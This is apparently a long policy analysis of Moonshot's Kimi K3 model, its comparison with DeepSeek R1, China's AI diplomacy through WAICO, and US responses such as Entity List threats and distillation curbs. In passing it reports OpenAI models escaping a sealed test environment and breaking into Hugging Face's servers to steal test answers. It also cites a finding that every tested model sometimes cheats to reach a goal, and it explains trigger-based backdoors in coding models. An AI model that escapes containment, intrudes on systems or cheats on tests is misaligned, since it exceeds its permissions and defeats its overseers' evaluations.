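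DeepSeek had also released a free, well-designed app that showed the model's reasoning as it worked. Few people had seen anything like it, and other laboratories soon had to show their models' reasoning too. K3 offered the public nothing as new, and many people could not use it because Moonshot's servers were overloaded. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the free version was always too busy when he tried it, and that $180 was a lot to pay for better access. Others found K3 slow even when they got through. K3 probably impressed programmers and people who follow AI rankings far more than the general public.

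R1's timing was lucky as well. It came out just before a series of American releases, so it was compared with models that were due for replacement. Within two weeks, Mowshowitz writes, it was very clear that the American laboratories were still ahead. K3 arrived a week after the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol and two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, so testers could immediately compare it with both, and they found it weaker overall. Only Google was between releases, having promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June.

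R1 also came out when labs had just begun to use reinforcement learning at large scale. They could still get big improvements cheaply from this trial-and-error training, which was behind R1's reasoning. Moonshot got much of K3's improvement by building a model about four times the size of R1. Mowshowitz calls this a great move but thinks Moonshot won't be able to repeat it for a while.

Mowshowitz argues that admirers of China, American hawks, supporters of open models and opponents of AI regulation all still want to hear that China has caught up. K3 was better evidence that it had than R1, which he puts about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about six for K3. On Chinese social media, one blogger called K3 a "source of our glory". Mowshowitz also has a reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. He wants American companies to keep their precautions, and people often argue for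 dropping them on the grounds that America has lost its lead.

### How surprising K3 was

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes widely about AI, thought K3 was very good but not another R1. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says it was roughly where he expected on the curve, "rather than an unexpected leap", but predicts that people will treat it as a DeepSeek moment anyway, especially as more of them hear about it. The unofficial Epoch score supports his assessment of K3, since it put the model exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, and the headlines support his prediction about the reaction.

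But many people in the industry had expected Chinese models to fall below that line. In *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria, a writer at the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, says that America had seemed for months to be pulling further ahead in the quality and size of its models. In his view, GLM-5.2 and then K3 showed that this was an illusion, and everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid".

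The illusion rested largely on a belief about chips. A week before the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that American export controls and the race to build data centres are both based on the assumption that computing power determines ability. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, had cast doubt on that assumption.

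Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis' founder, agreed that a small, talented team had made up for much of its shortage of computing power. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Moonshot had not disclosed what hardware it used to build K3, so outsiders could not tell how short of computing power it had been. Its overloaded servers suggest that the shortage still mattered. Somaia thinks a small laboratory can make a frontier model, but she treats being able to afford to serve one to customers as a separate matter.

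The strongest case for a turning point came from roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large online following. He wrote that Chinese laboratories were no longer far behind, that K3 was "at least on par with the modern public frontier models", and that people could not keep assuming a competitive margin. But he expected users to find K3 somewhat less useful in practice than its scores suggested.

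The tests contradicted roon's claim of parity, and Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, called K3 "still pre-Mythos". But roon was right that Moonshot was no longer far behind. K3 surprised people who had expected the chip shortage to hold China back, but not those who had expected the trend to continue. DeepSeek's R1 surprised a much wider public, many of whom had never heard of a strong Chinese AI lab.

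### The effect in Washington

The label "DeepSeek moment" best fits K3's political effect. Mowshowitz writes that since R1, each exciting Chinese release has revived the idea in Washington that China has caught up or soon will, and that this reasoning has substantially influenced policy. K3 had the same effect within a day. On 17 July David Sacks called its results "concerning" and warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He used the warning to support his case for light regulation. Within days, however, reporters learned that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, which would restrict the American market.

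Chatham House objects that both responses are about who has the best AI and neither deals with what the models do. In the week after K3's launch, news broke that OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A ban on Chinese models would not have prevented that, because an American company was running its own models in an American data centre.

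K3, whose weights anyone could soon download, made officials reconsider their policies even though it was about six months behind the leading American models. In that sense it was a second DeepSeek moment, although investors had recovered from it by early August.

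## How commentators linked K3 to China's rule-setting

People in Washington worried about what K3 meant for America's lead. Specialists in Chinese policy were more interested in whether a model this good would help Beijing win other countries over to its ideas about governing AI. Chatham House's commentary *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (13 August 2026) makes the fullest case that it would. It argues that without impressive models that people around the world want to use, China's attempts to lead AI governance "would lack traction".

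The commentary is short and leaves some of its reasoning implicit. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Chinese companies offer models that are close to the frontier, open-weight and cheaper than American ones.
2. Developers, companies and governments around the world adopt them.
3. The adopters come to rely on Chinese technology and to think better of China.
4. Their governments join WAICO or support China's positions, and China gains influence over the norms for AI.

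The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. It gets much thinner after that.

### A strong, open and cheaper model

In mid-August K3 was third on the Vals Index, another ranking of AI models, behind two versions of Claude. Artificial Analysis had also ranked it third in July. K3 was still about six months behind the frontier, but most buyers don't need the best model available. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Zheng (2026) in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that the leading Chinese open-weight models cost less to run and could easily handle most tasks. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says Chinese models have 90% of the capabilities of an American one, a round figure that helps explain why people buy them.

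K3's price fits the argument less well. Within days of the launch, Irene Zhang, a writer at ChinaTalk, pointed out that K3 cost more than earlier Chinese open models, and that the higher cost would be a real burden for the Global South countries Xi was courting. Bank of America's analysts called its price the highest yet for a Chinese model, according to O'Brien. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, replied to Zhang that the cost wouldn't matter once Moonshot published the weights.

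Schneider's reply was too hasty, because free weights remove only the developer's charge and someone still has to pay for the chips. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the price of using an open model depends mainly on the cost of computing, which the developer has little control over. Most of the first outside companies to offer K3 charged the same as Moonshot.

A better reply to Zhang is that nobody has to use K3. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish cheaper models, which are good enough to translate documents or answer routine questions from the public. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) quotes an expert on Chinese AI who saw K3 as an "ambitious, even risky" attempt to shed Chinese models' image as the cheap alternative. If so, China gains mostly prestige from K3 and gains users from the cheaper models. Chatham House's argument works better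 for Chinese models as a group than for K3 alone.

### Who uses Chinese models

Chatham House's main evidence of adoption comes from the South China Morning Post, which reported nearly one billion cumulative downloads of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The number is large but hard to interpret, because a company that downloads the same model to 100 machines can add 100 to the total, while one that uses Qwen through a hosting service adds nothing. The total also includes models small enough to run on a laptop. Chatham House gives no breakdown by country, so the figure can't show how much of this use is in the Global South.

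Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for what they use. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and that foreign demand now drives their growth, but it gives no figures. Sinica's podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions a report that about 80% of the companies backed by the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz run on Chinese open models. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also says that Chinese open-weight models are spreading worldwide, and stresses that users are free to customise them.

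Kendra Schaefer says in a Trivium China podcast that companies everywhere want cheap AI that they can control, and that almost all the suppliers are currently Chinese. TikTok had to compete with Meta, and the shopping app Temu with Amazon, but Chinese makers of open models face few serious American rivals. Schaefer calls this a matter of supply and demand more than of rivalry between China and the United States. She expects Chinese models to do best over the long term in the Global South, where many start-ups and public bodies have little money and where subscriptions and regional blocks make American models harder to use.

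People clearly use Chinese models widely, but there is very little evidence about their use in the countries that joined WAICO. The clearest example is from Lily Ottinger, also of ChinaTalk, who learned while touring Chinese laboratories that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan with its project on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Ottinger did not name the company or say whether the project used an open-weight model.

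The best-documented users are in the United States, which counts against the argument. Anysphere built a leading product on a Moonshot model, and many of Andreessen Horowitz's companies apparently made similar choices, yet the US government did not move closer to WAICO and instead considered banning the models. American start-ups choose models for their price and quality, and those choices don't affect US foreign policy.

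Chatham House therefore has to assume that adoption works differently in poorer countries. That may well be true, because governments there are often among the largest buyers of technology and have fewer alternatives. But nobody has yet shown that using Chinese models changed a country's position on AI governance.

### Reliance and goodwill

An open-weight model is an odd way to create the dependence on Chinese technology that Schaefer thinks Beijing wants. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, warns Washington that no ban can recall K3's weights once someone has downloaded them. Beijing can't recall them either. A ministry that runs K3 on its own servers can keep using it after a quarrel with China, whereas one renting Claude Fable 5 in June would have lost access when Anthropic withdrew the model to comply with an American order.

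This independence is the attraction for many governments. The guests on Sinica discussed how the United States strengthens the case for sovereign AI everywhere by restricting its best models while Chinese weights circulate freely. PBS quotes an analyst at the Shanghai conference who took Xi's speech as a signal that China can be a reliable partner for developing countries. An open model makes that signal more believable because a country using it doesn't have to trust the developer to keep the service running.

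So open weights produce goodwill more easily than dependence, which is more likely to come from whatever a country needs to run the model. According to Alex He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng says the company can give its models away because competitors would find it difficult to run them well and harder still to run them very cheaply. Customers face the same difficulty, so a government that has the weights may still need a Chinese company's engineers, data centre or chips.

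Triolo told Zheng that the real competition is over which parts of the American and Chinese "stacks" the Global South adopts. A stack is all the technology behind an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and apps. Triolo thinks China has a significant advantage, partly because Huawei and other Chinese companies have already built much of the digital infrastructure in developing countries. A country can replace an AI model much more easily than its telephone network or data centres.

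Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, says it is "almost beside the point" whether China's future models have open weights. She reads Xi's commitment to openness as a broader promise that Chinese companies will keep sharing know-how, infrastructure and other resources. If Loke is right, China could stop publishing its best models and still have something to offer. But the offer would look much more like ordinary development aid, and a private company's model would add less to it.

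Goodwill also depends on what China does elsewhere. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Zheng that China's biggest structural disadvantage is the distrust it faces in the Global North. Schneider met American AI investors who admired Xi's speech and wished their own president would offer the world such a vision. He advised them to be sceptical of it. It reminded him of Xi's speech at Davos in January 2017, which presented China as a defender of open trade. Within weeks of that speech, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system, and disputes with Japan, Australia and India followed. Alex He also compares the two speeches, and recalls that the West responded to the Davos one with considerable scepticism.

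### Members for WAICO

One objection to linking K3 with WAICO is that WAICO came first. China proposed it a year earlier and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters, as Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, reported at the time. China's wider offer to the developing world predates even DeepSeek R1.

K3 could not have played a part in the founding, because the 29 founders signed the Agreement on the day the model launched and must have decided to do so earlier. The eight countries that followed by the end of July had almost certainly also decided before they could learn much about K3.

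Chatham House can reply that its claim is about why countries respond to China's proposals, not where the proposals came from. Li proposed WAICO six months after R1 showed that a Chinese company could make a strong model. On this reading, K3 is the latest in a series of models that made China a more convincing leader, and its own effect will appear only among countries that join later. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

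But Chatham House quotes no founding government as saying that it joined because of Chinese models, and the founders had other possible reasons. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela are all on bad terms with Washington and would probably have welcomed such a body whatever they thought of the models. (Chatham House describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, which is a stretch for Russia, Belarus and Serbia.)

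Other members may simply want help, and could join WAICO for training and money without ever using a Chinese model. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva ten days before the WAICO signing. According to Graylin and colleagues, most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to capacity building. WAICO offers capacity building, and Alex He expects China to pay for much of WAICO's work and to draw on its experience in creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank.

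Schaefer links the models and the organisation more directly. In comments for DigiChina, she describes WAICO as a bet on countries that can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules made in institutions they didn't help build. Many countries have both problems, and China offers a solution to each. She also notes that China has rarely had much success with organisations of this kind.

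Alex He suspects that WAICO will become a coalition centred on China rather than a global body. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society considers two interpretations. One is that China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN can agree on anything binding. The other is that WAICO's programme overlaps so closely with a proposed UN fund that the two could work together. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. If so, WAICO could be useful to its members while giving China little control over what they think.

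### From software to norms

Downloading a model does not commit a country to Chinese rules. K3's licence has nothing to do with how a government regulates AI, and WAICO cannot bind its members. Any influence on norms has to be less direct.

China's influence could come through the models themselves. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the campaign group Human Rights in China says that Chinese models still reflect the country's political and ideological restrictions, and warns that these could influence AI systems elsewhere. If a school abroad builds a chatbot on such a model, its pupils may get evasive answers about Chinese politics, even though their own country never adopted those restrictions. If the model's weights are open, the school can retrain it to remove the restrictions, but only if it notices them and has the skill to do so. This kind of influence affects what people read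 more than how governments vote.

Technical standards are another possible route, and Americans have also argued for it. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in 2024 that the United States would have to set the global standard for AI, and would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI to do so, because open software and open protocols (shared rules for how programs communicate) tend to become the standards everyone uses. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball says some of his work on this later went into American AI strategy. So people in both governments have believed that the country whose open models spread furthest will shape the technology most.

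This is the most convincing version of the argument. If programmers in 50 countries build agents on Chinese models, a Chinese protocol for connecting those agents has a good chance of becoming the default. But the 50 governments won't necessarily share China's views on censorship or facial recognition. Chatham House points out that when China refers to "human control" of AI, it effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A country can install Chinese software without creating similar bodies.

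### Other accounts of the link

Xiaomeng Lu also connects China's models with its diplomacy. She thinks Xi spoke more about safety because those models had come close to the frontier. She notes in DigiChina that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state asked the UN in 2025 to set binding limits on AI development. Lu thinks Beijing now has more reason to show such people that it shares their concerns, especially in countries where it wants Chinese AI to sell.

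Lu's account has an advantage over Chatham House's because it doesn't depend on evidence about what happened inside WAICO's member states. It predicts that Chinese leaders will talk more about safety as their models improve, and Xi did, but it can't be used to judge whether anyone was persuaded.

Thome, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, makes a more modest claim. She treats the conference as a turning point because Chinese models were gaining users abroad at the same time as Beijing had become more comfortable offering the world a non-Western approach to governance. She doesn't say either caused the other. She thinks the approach is working, and cites the conference's own figures for its online audience, which rose from about 253 million in 2020 to over two billion in 2024. Those figures are weak support because they stop before R1 and Thome doesn't say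 how many of the viewers were outside China.

Alex He, a senior fellow at the Canadian think tank CIGI, writes that WAICO and K3 "sent the same signal" that China would keep its AI open for now. In his view, open models let Beijing extend its domestic AI strategy to other countries, and WAICO gives it a permanent place to do this. But he warns that the policy suits a country that is catching up, and that Chinese companies that reach the frontier will have more reason to protect their weights, staff and intellectual property.

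That warning exposes a weakness in Chatham House's argument, which depends on Chinese models being both open and close to the frontier. China has less reason to keep its models open as they get closer to the frontier.

### Mowshowitz on openness and control

Zvi Mowshowitz gives rule-setting no role in his explanation of China's openness. In his review of K3, he argues that China has not caught up and that its leaders know this. He thinks they have chosen to be fast followers. In his account, American laboratories find out what works, and Chinese ones copy it, often by distillation, while concentrating on making it efficient and getting it into use. Taking the lead would require a huge, difficult and expensive change of strategy, which would take a long time even if American companies stopped work.

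Mowshowitz argues that openness helps a follower by spreading Chinese models widely and bringing prestige, which he calls "aura farming." He considers the strategy highly reasonable for a country in China's position. He says he has no inside information and is describing how he would bet.

Mowshowitz doubts that the government drives every decision to publish. He thinks Alibaba returned to releasing Qwen openly because its closed models were not good enough to sell, not because Beijing told it to. The heads of Chinese laboratories likewise told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no official pressure to close their weights and that Alibaba's choices were commercial. In his diplomacy, Xi was offering the world models that private companies had decided to give away for their own reasons, which could change.

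Dean Ball was surprised that China still allowed companies to publish models as good as K3. He thought about three-quarters of the explanation was "strategic blindness", a failure to see how powerful AI could become, and the rest was China's shortage of chips for serving customers and its usual enthusiasm for exports. Mowshowitz agreed that Chinese leaders didn't yet understand the situation, but he would have expected them to take this risk anyway. He estimated about a 10% chance that people would regret K3's release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a serious mistake.

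Mowshowitz expects the decision to be harder for the next generation of models. Xi's speech supported both open models and firm control, but nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. He writes that K3 "is approaching the point where the contradictions become apparent". He predicts that China will keep its models open for as long as it can and then, as it did with Covid, clamp down hard the moment it feels it must.

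*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds the same tension in the speech. The newsletter AI Under Heaven instead called the speech an unmistakable signal in favour of openness.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese officials see any contradiction. He says they see AI as a normal technology like the internet, so the sensible policy is to spread it as widely as possible and have good cybersecurity. That position is easier to hold while the models are no better at hacking than K3. Zakaria wonders whether officials would still hold it if a Chinese model became as capable as Claude Mythos.

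If Mowshowitz is right, K3 helped China's diplomacy partly because it was good enough to impress people but far enough behind the frontier for Beijing to let anyone have it.

### Whether Moonshot timed the launch for the speech

Many writers treated K3's launch and Xi's speech as connected. DigiChina's editors called the release "seemingly coordinated", and O'Brien thought a coincidence unlikely. On the day of the speech, Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Moonshot had underscored Xi's point about open models by unveiling K3 at the conference.

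None of these commentators offers evidence except the dates, and Semafor gets those slightly wrong, since Moonshot launched K3 before the conference opened. A copy of the company's announcement in the newsletter Sinocism (2026) shows a time of 6:58 p.m. on 16 July but no time zone. Moonshot made the announcement the evening before the speech if that is Beijing time, or on the morning of 17 July in China if it is American time.

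Coincidence is a plausible explanation for the timing. Sinica counted K3 as the fourth arguably frontier-level Chinese release in a month. If four releases were scattered at random over 30 days, the chance of at least one falling on the day of the speech or the day before would be about 24%.

Moonshot had good commercial reasons to choose its launch date. The conference sold some 200,000 tickets and attracted reporters from around the world, and Moonshot had a stand there under giant illuminated letters spelling "KIMI". It had been looking for investors since June, and after the launch it told them it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. It also had rivals to beat. Axios reported on 16 July that DeepSeek was expected to release an updated model soon, and Alibaba had a new version of Qwen in preview.

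Moonshot could also have known that Xi was coming without being told by an official. Sinocism had announced his appearance in advance, and Axios mentioned it in its report on the launch.

K3's launch illustrated Xi's speech poorly, if the government arranged it for that purpose. The model was a showpiece of open AI, but it was still closed when Xi praised openness, and he never mentioned it. Samm Sacks, who visited Moonshot's stand, found it fairly bare compared with the others and was offered a chance to win free tokens for following the company on social media.

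Officials may still have known about the launch. Irene Zhang believes that the Cyberspace Administration is in close contact with the laboratories and probably always knows what a new model can do before release. If so, it could probably have asked Moonshot to wait a week, but evidently it did not. Most likely, Moonshot chose the date to take advantage of the conference, and any officials who knew about it saw no reason to object.

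## How Washington and other governments responded

The Trump administration had considered acting against Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published four days after the launch, describes several plans from 2025. Officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of them. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. People who saw Chinese AI mainly as a security threat had more influence, and K3 gave them a reason to try again. This account rests on anonymous sources, because neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios' questions.

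### What each measure would do

An outright ban on advanced Chinese models would be the hardest to enforce. As Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, people can download open weights, so a ban would have to reach every copy. A ban might still work better against K3 than against most open models, because K3 needs at least a whole data-centre server and the government could put pressure on the cloud companies that rent the model out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

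The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that others may not supply with American goods or technology without a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to add. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) sets out the terms of Megaspeed's recent listing. Its suppliers need a licence for every item that American export rules cover, and officials presume that they will refuse applications.

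Axios probably exaggerates in writing that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its models. The list restricts what people send to a company, so downloading its free weights would not obviously break the rules. Commerce put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, and Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 a year and a half later. A listing would, however, make it harder for Moonshot to get American chips, and large cloud companies, which need an agreement with Moonshot before they can rent out K3, would be reluctant to sign one.

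The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No company could honestly give that guarantee, since nobody knows how to inspect a model's trillions of parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. Mowshowitz, who had heard about the proposal privately, calls it a de facto ban on cloud providers serving these models. He considers it "deeply stupid" because it would drive business to competitors and accomplish nothing.

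Under the mildest plan, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would issue a warning about Chinese laboratories. Officials worry about backdoors, which are behaviours that a developer trains a model to show only in response to a trigger. For example, a coding model might write safe programs for most users but insert a weakness when it sees a particular customer's name. A warning would not prohibit anything, but a bank that ignored one would have to justify that decision after a breach. Axios' sources spoke only of potential backdoors and gave no evidence that K3 has one.

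| Measure | Before K3 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on advanced Chinese models | Officials tried to impose de facto bans in 2025 and failed | Not adopted |
| Entity List | Dropped in 2025; a panel approved new listings in June 2026, but the administration held off | Threatened in July; no sign of a new listing of a Chinese model developer |
| Liability for hosting companies | Dropped in 2025 | Not adopted; still an option in August |
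| Supply-chain rules from the Commerce Department | Drafted and dropped in 2025 | Not adopted; still an option in August |
| Official warnings about hidden flaws | Dropped in 2025 | Under discussion in July; no sign of a formal advisory |
| Limits on government use | Several departments blocked their staff from using Chinese AI | In force |

### Threats in July and little action afterwards

Just before K3, the administration came close to adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. An interagency panel approved the additions, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

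K3 made officials more willing to threaten China in public. In the week after the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that the administration might be preparing to act against particular companies without broadly restricting open models.

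In early August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit powerful closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies wanting to please the American government. Moonshot had not submitted K3 for the White House's 30-day review.

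Kyle Chan of Brookings concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the framework could even help Chinese developers, since American companies with closed models would face a review that publishers of open weights could skip. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had not released the framework's text and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

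According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by 15 October the administration had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. In late November, the Commerce Department added to the Entity List seven companies that it considered likely to divert advanced chips. The companies, which include Megaspeed, are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and none of them makes models.

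Diplomacy is probably the main reason for the delay. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and listing China's best-known AI companies before any of those meetings would have strained it. Chan had already suggested, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, that Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi. American businesses also had reasons to object, because many start-ups build on Chinese models.

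### The dispute over Dean Ball's prediction

Dean Ball of OpenAI set off the angriest argument of the week with a forecast. He guessed in a post about K3 that the administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. He thought it could do this without a ban. Each agency could issue informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin reporting possible backdoors, which "needn't be that well justified" to make banks and other regulated businesses nervous enough to stay away.

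Ball added that the government probably wouldn't want to frighten the big cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to less trustworthy hosts. He assumed officials would find a middle course.

Many readers took Ball's post as a proposal from an OpenAI employee to protect his employer. David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He said they had "laid their cards on the table" and urged the rest of Silicon Valley to do the same. Mowshowitz calls this a disingenuous misreading of the post.

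Ball replied to Sacks that the departments of war, transportation, energy, agriculture and commerce, along with NASA and Congress, had all blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, citing poorly justified claims of danger. He wrote that this had already sent a message to regulated companies. All of it had happened under Trump. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, replied by calling Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot". He also said Congress had passed a law in 2026 that restricted only some uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, and allowed waivers.

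Congress can pass a narrow law while departments impose wider rules on their own staff, so Michael's point doesn't refute Ball's. Michael was also an odd defender of Chinese models' access to government work, because he had helped declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz jokes that Michael wanted K3 to be easier to use in a government contract than Claude.

Ball's own preference differed from his prediction. Mowshowitz, who has followed his work for years, says that Ball opposes a ban on Chinese open models. Ball wrote that he might be comfortable with the release of open weights at K3's level of risk, and he had supported open models while in government. But he argued that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end with the state providing AI as a public utility, which he called a "dystopian hellscape". He also thought frontier models were approaching the point where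 publishing their weights would be too dangerous.

The prediction was easy to misread as advice because it explained how to discourage the use of a rival's products without much evidence and called this the government's best strategy. Even Mowshowitz describes it as partly a subtle hint about how the White House could act if it decided it had to. Ball later said the hostility had made it effectively impossible for him to keep posting this kind of analysis.

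Ball's forecast has held up fairly well. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that the actual approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Another described a campaign to highlight possible backdoors. Zhou's October summary also describes procurement restrictions instead of a ban. But no financial regulator is known to have issued the kind of bulletin Ball imagined, and agencies had started blocking Chinese AI before he made the forecast.

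It is less clear whether Sacks was right about the laboratories. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) also reported that lobbyists wanted Washington to treat open models as a security threat. But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and Mowshowitz insists that OpenAI and Anthropic were not behind the push. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, points out that both companies would gain from a ban, but that doesn't prove they asked for one.

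### Distillation, chips and American open models

Administration officials agreed more readily on distillation than on a ban. They accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, though the dates make that hard to support for most of K3's training. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, praised distillation that makes smaller and more efficient models but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology.

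In practice, illicit distillation differs from legitimate distillation in scale, permission and concealment. A laboratory may be unable to tell from its own traffic which customers are distilling its models without permission. Chan told PBS that separating them from legitimate customers would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought the government could help by getting American laboratories to share information. PBS also describes a House bill against distillation, though Chan found it hard to judge how far it would go.

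The laboratories acted sooner. In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and abilities, and announced several defences. Zhou explains that one, "preserved thinking", stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning in a structured form. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. A person familiar with the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model told Reuters that such measures contributed to it. If so, they have already slowed Chinese developers more than any of Bessent's threats have.

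Both supporters and opponents of chip export controls could use K3 to argue their case. A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia processors to build the model, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House*, an article for The Next Web (Stan, 2026). If the official was right, K3 is evidence that banned chips are getting past the controls and that enforcement needs to improve. Supporters of looser exports argue that China will build strong models anyway and might as well do it on American hardware. Mowshowitz considers it "actively suicidal" to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the computing power to run them and train even better ones. Moonshot's overloaded servers support his view, because they show that the company could have used more chips immediately.

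American policy moved towards tighter controls in the autumn. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to relations with China after Trump's November visit. The Commerce Department filed the rule against Megaspeed and the six other firms on 23 November, four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It did not allege that the firms had already diverted any chips.

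The third answer was to compete by publishing more American models. One of Axios' sources described this as going on the offensive, with the government encouraging a more innovative open-source industry at home. This would give start-ups a replacement for the Chinese models that officials want them to stop using. In July, though, Axios described powerful American alternatives as "limited at best". Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and has an obvious reason to, since anyone who runs a free model needs chips. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, through its Llama series, but its best model trailed K3 on the unofficial Epoch score.

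Open models are expensive to make and hard to charge for. Ball says that while he was in government, many people lobbied him to support a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at subsidised rates and then give them away. Zhou counts efforts to strengthen American open models as part of Washington's emerging response.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* rejects the focus on China and proposes safety tests for models from every country. Testers would look for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before and after a model's release, and a model might have to pass before companies could sell it in the United States. The proposal goes well beyond the voluntary framework the White House had just written. It could stop companies from offering an open model, but people could still download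 it.

### Chatham House's advice to Britain

A week after K3's launch, Chatham House advised the British government not to copy any American ban, arguing that a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. Its commentary cites Andreessen Horowitz's 80% figure for reliance on Chinese models, but applies it only to start-ups that use open models, a narrower claim than the one made on the Sinica podcast.

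Chatham House argues that governments should judge models by what they can do rather than where they were made. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had shown that dangerous behaviour could come from any country's AI. Chatham House finds that none of Washington's proposed tools would have helped in that case. Sanctions for intellectual-property theft don't limit what a model can do once people have it. Reviews before release are voluntary, and the incident took place inside a private research environment before any review would have begun.

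Chatham House criticizes both Washington's policy and Xi's offer as mainly about who may have the models, although Xi also called for human control of AI. It wants Britain to rely instead on its own AI Security Institute, which had just found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to achieve a goal.

This advice is good but incomplete. The institute's joint assessment of K3 with its American counterpart shows that such testing can work across borders, but a model's origin still matters in some ways. Washington could order Anthropic to restrict Fable within hours, while neither Washington nor London has that power over Moonshot. A tester may also miss a well-hidden backdoor, so a buyer has to consider who trained the model. The British institute can measure a model's dangers but cannot keep it off the market, and Chatham House does not explain what should happen when a freely downloadable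 model fails a test.

### The European Union and the Global South

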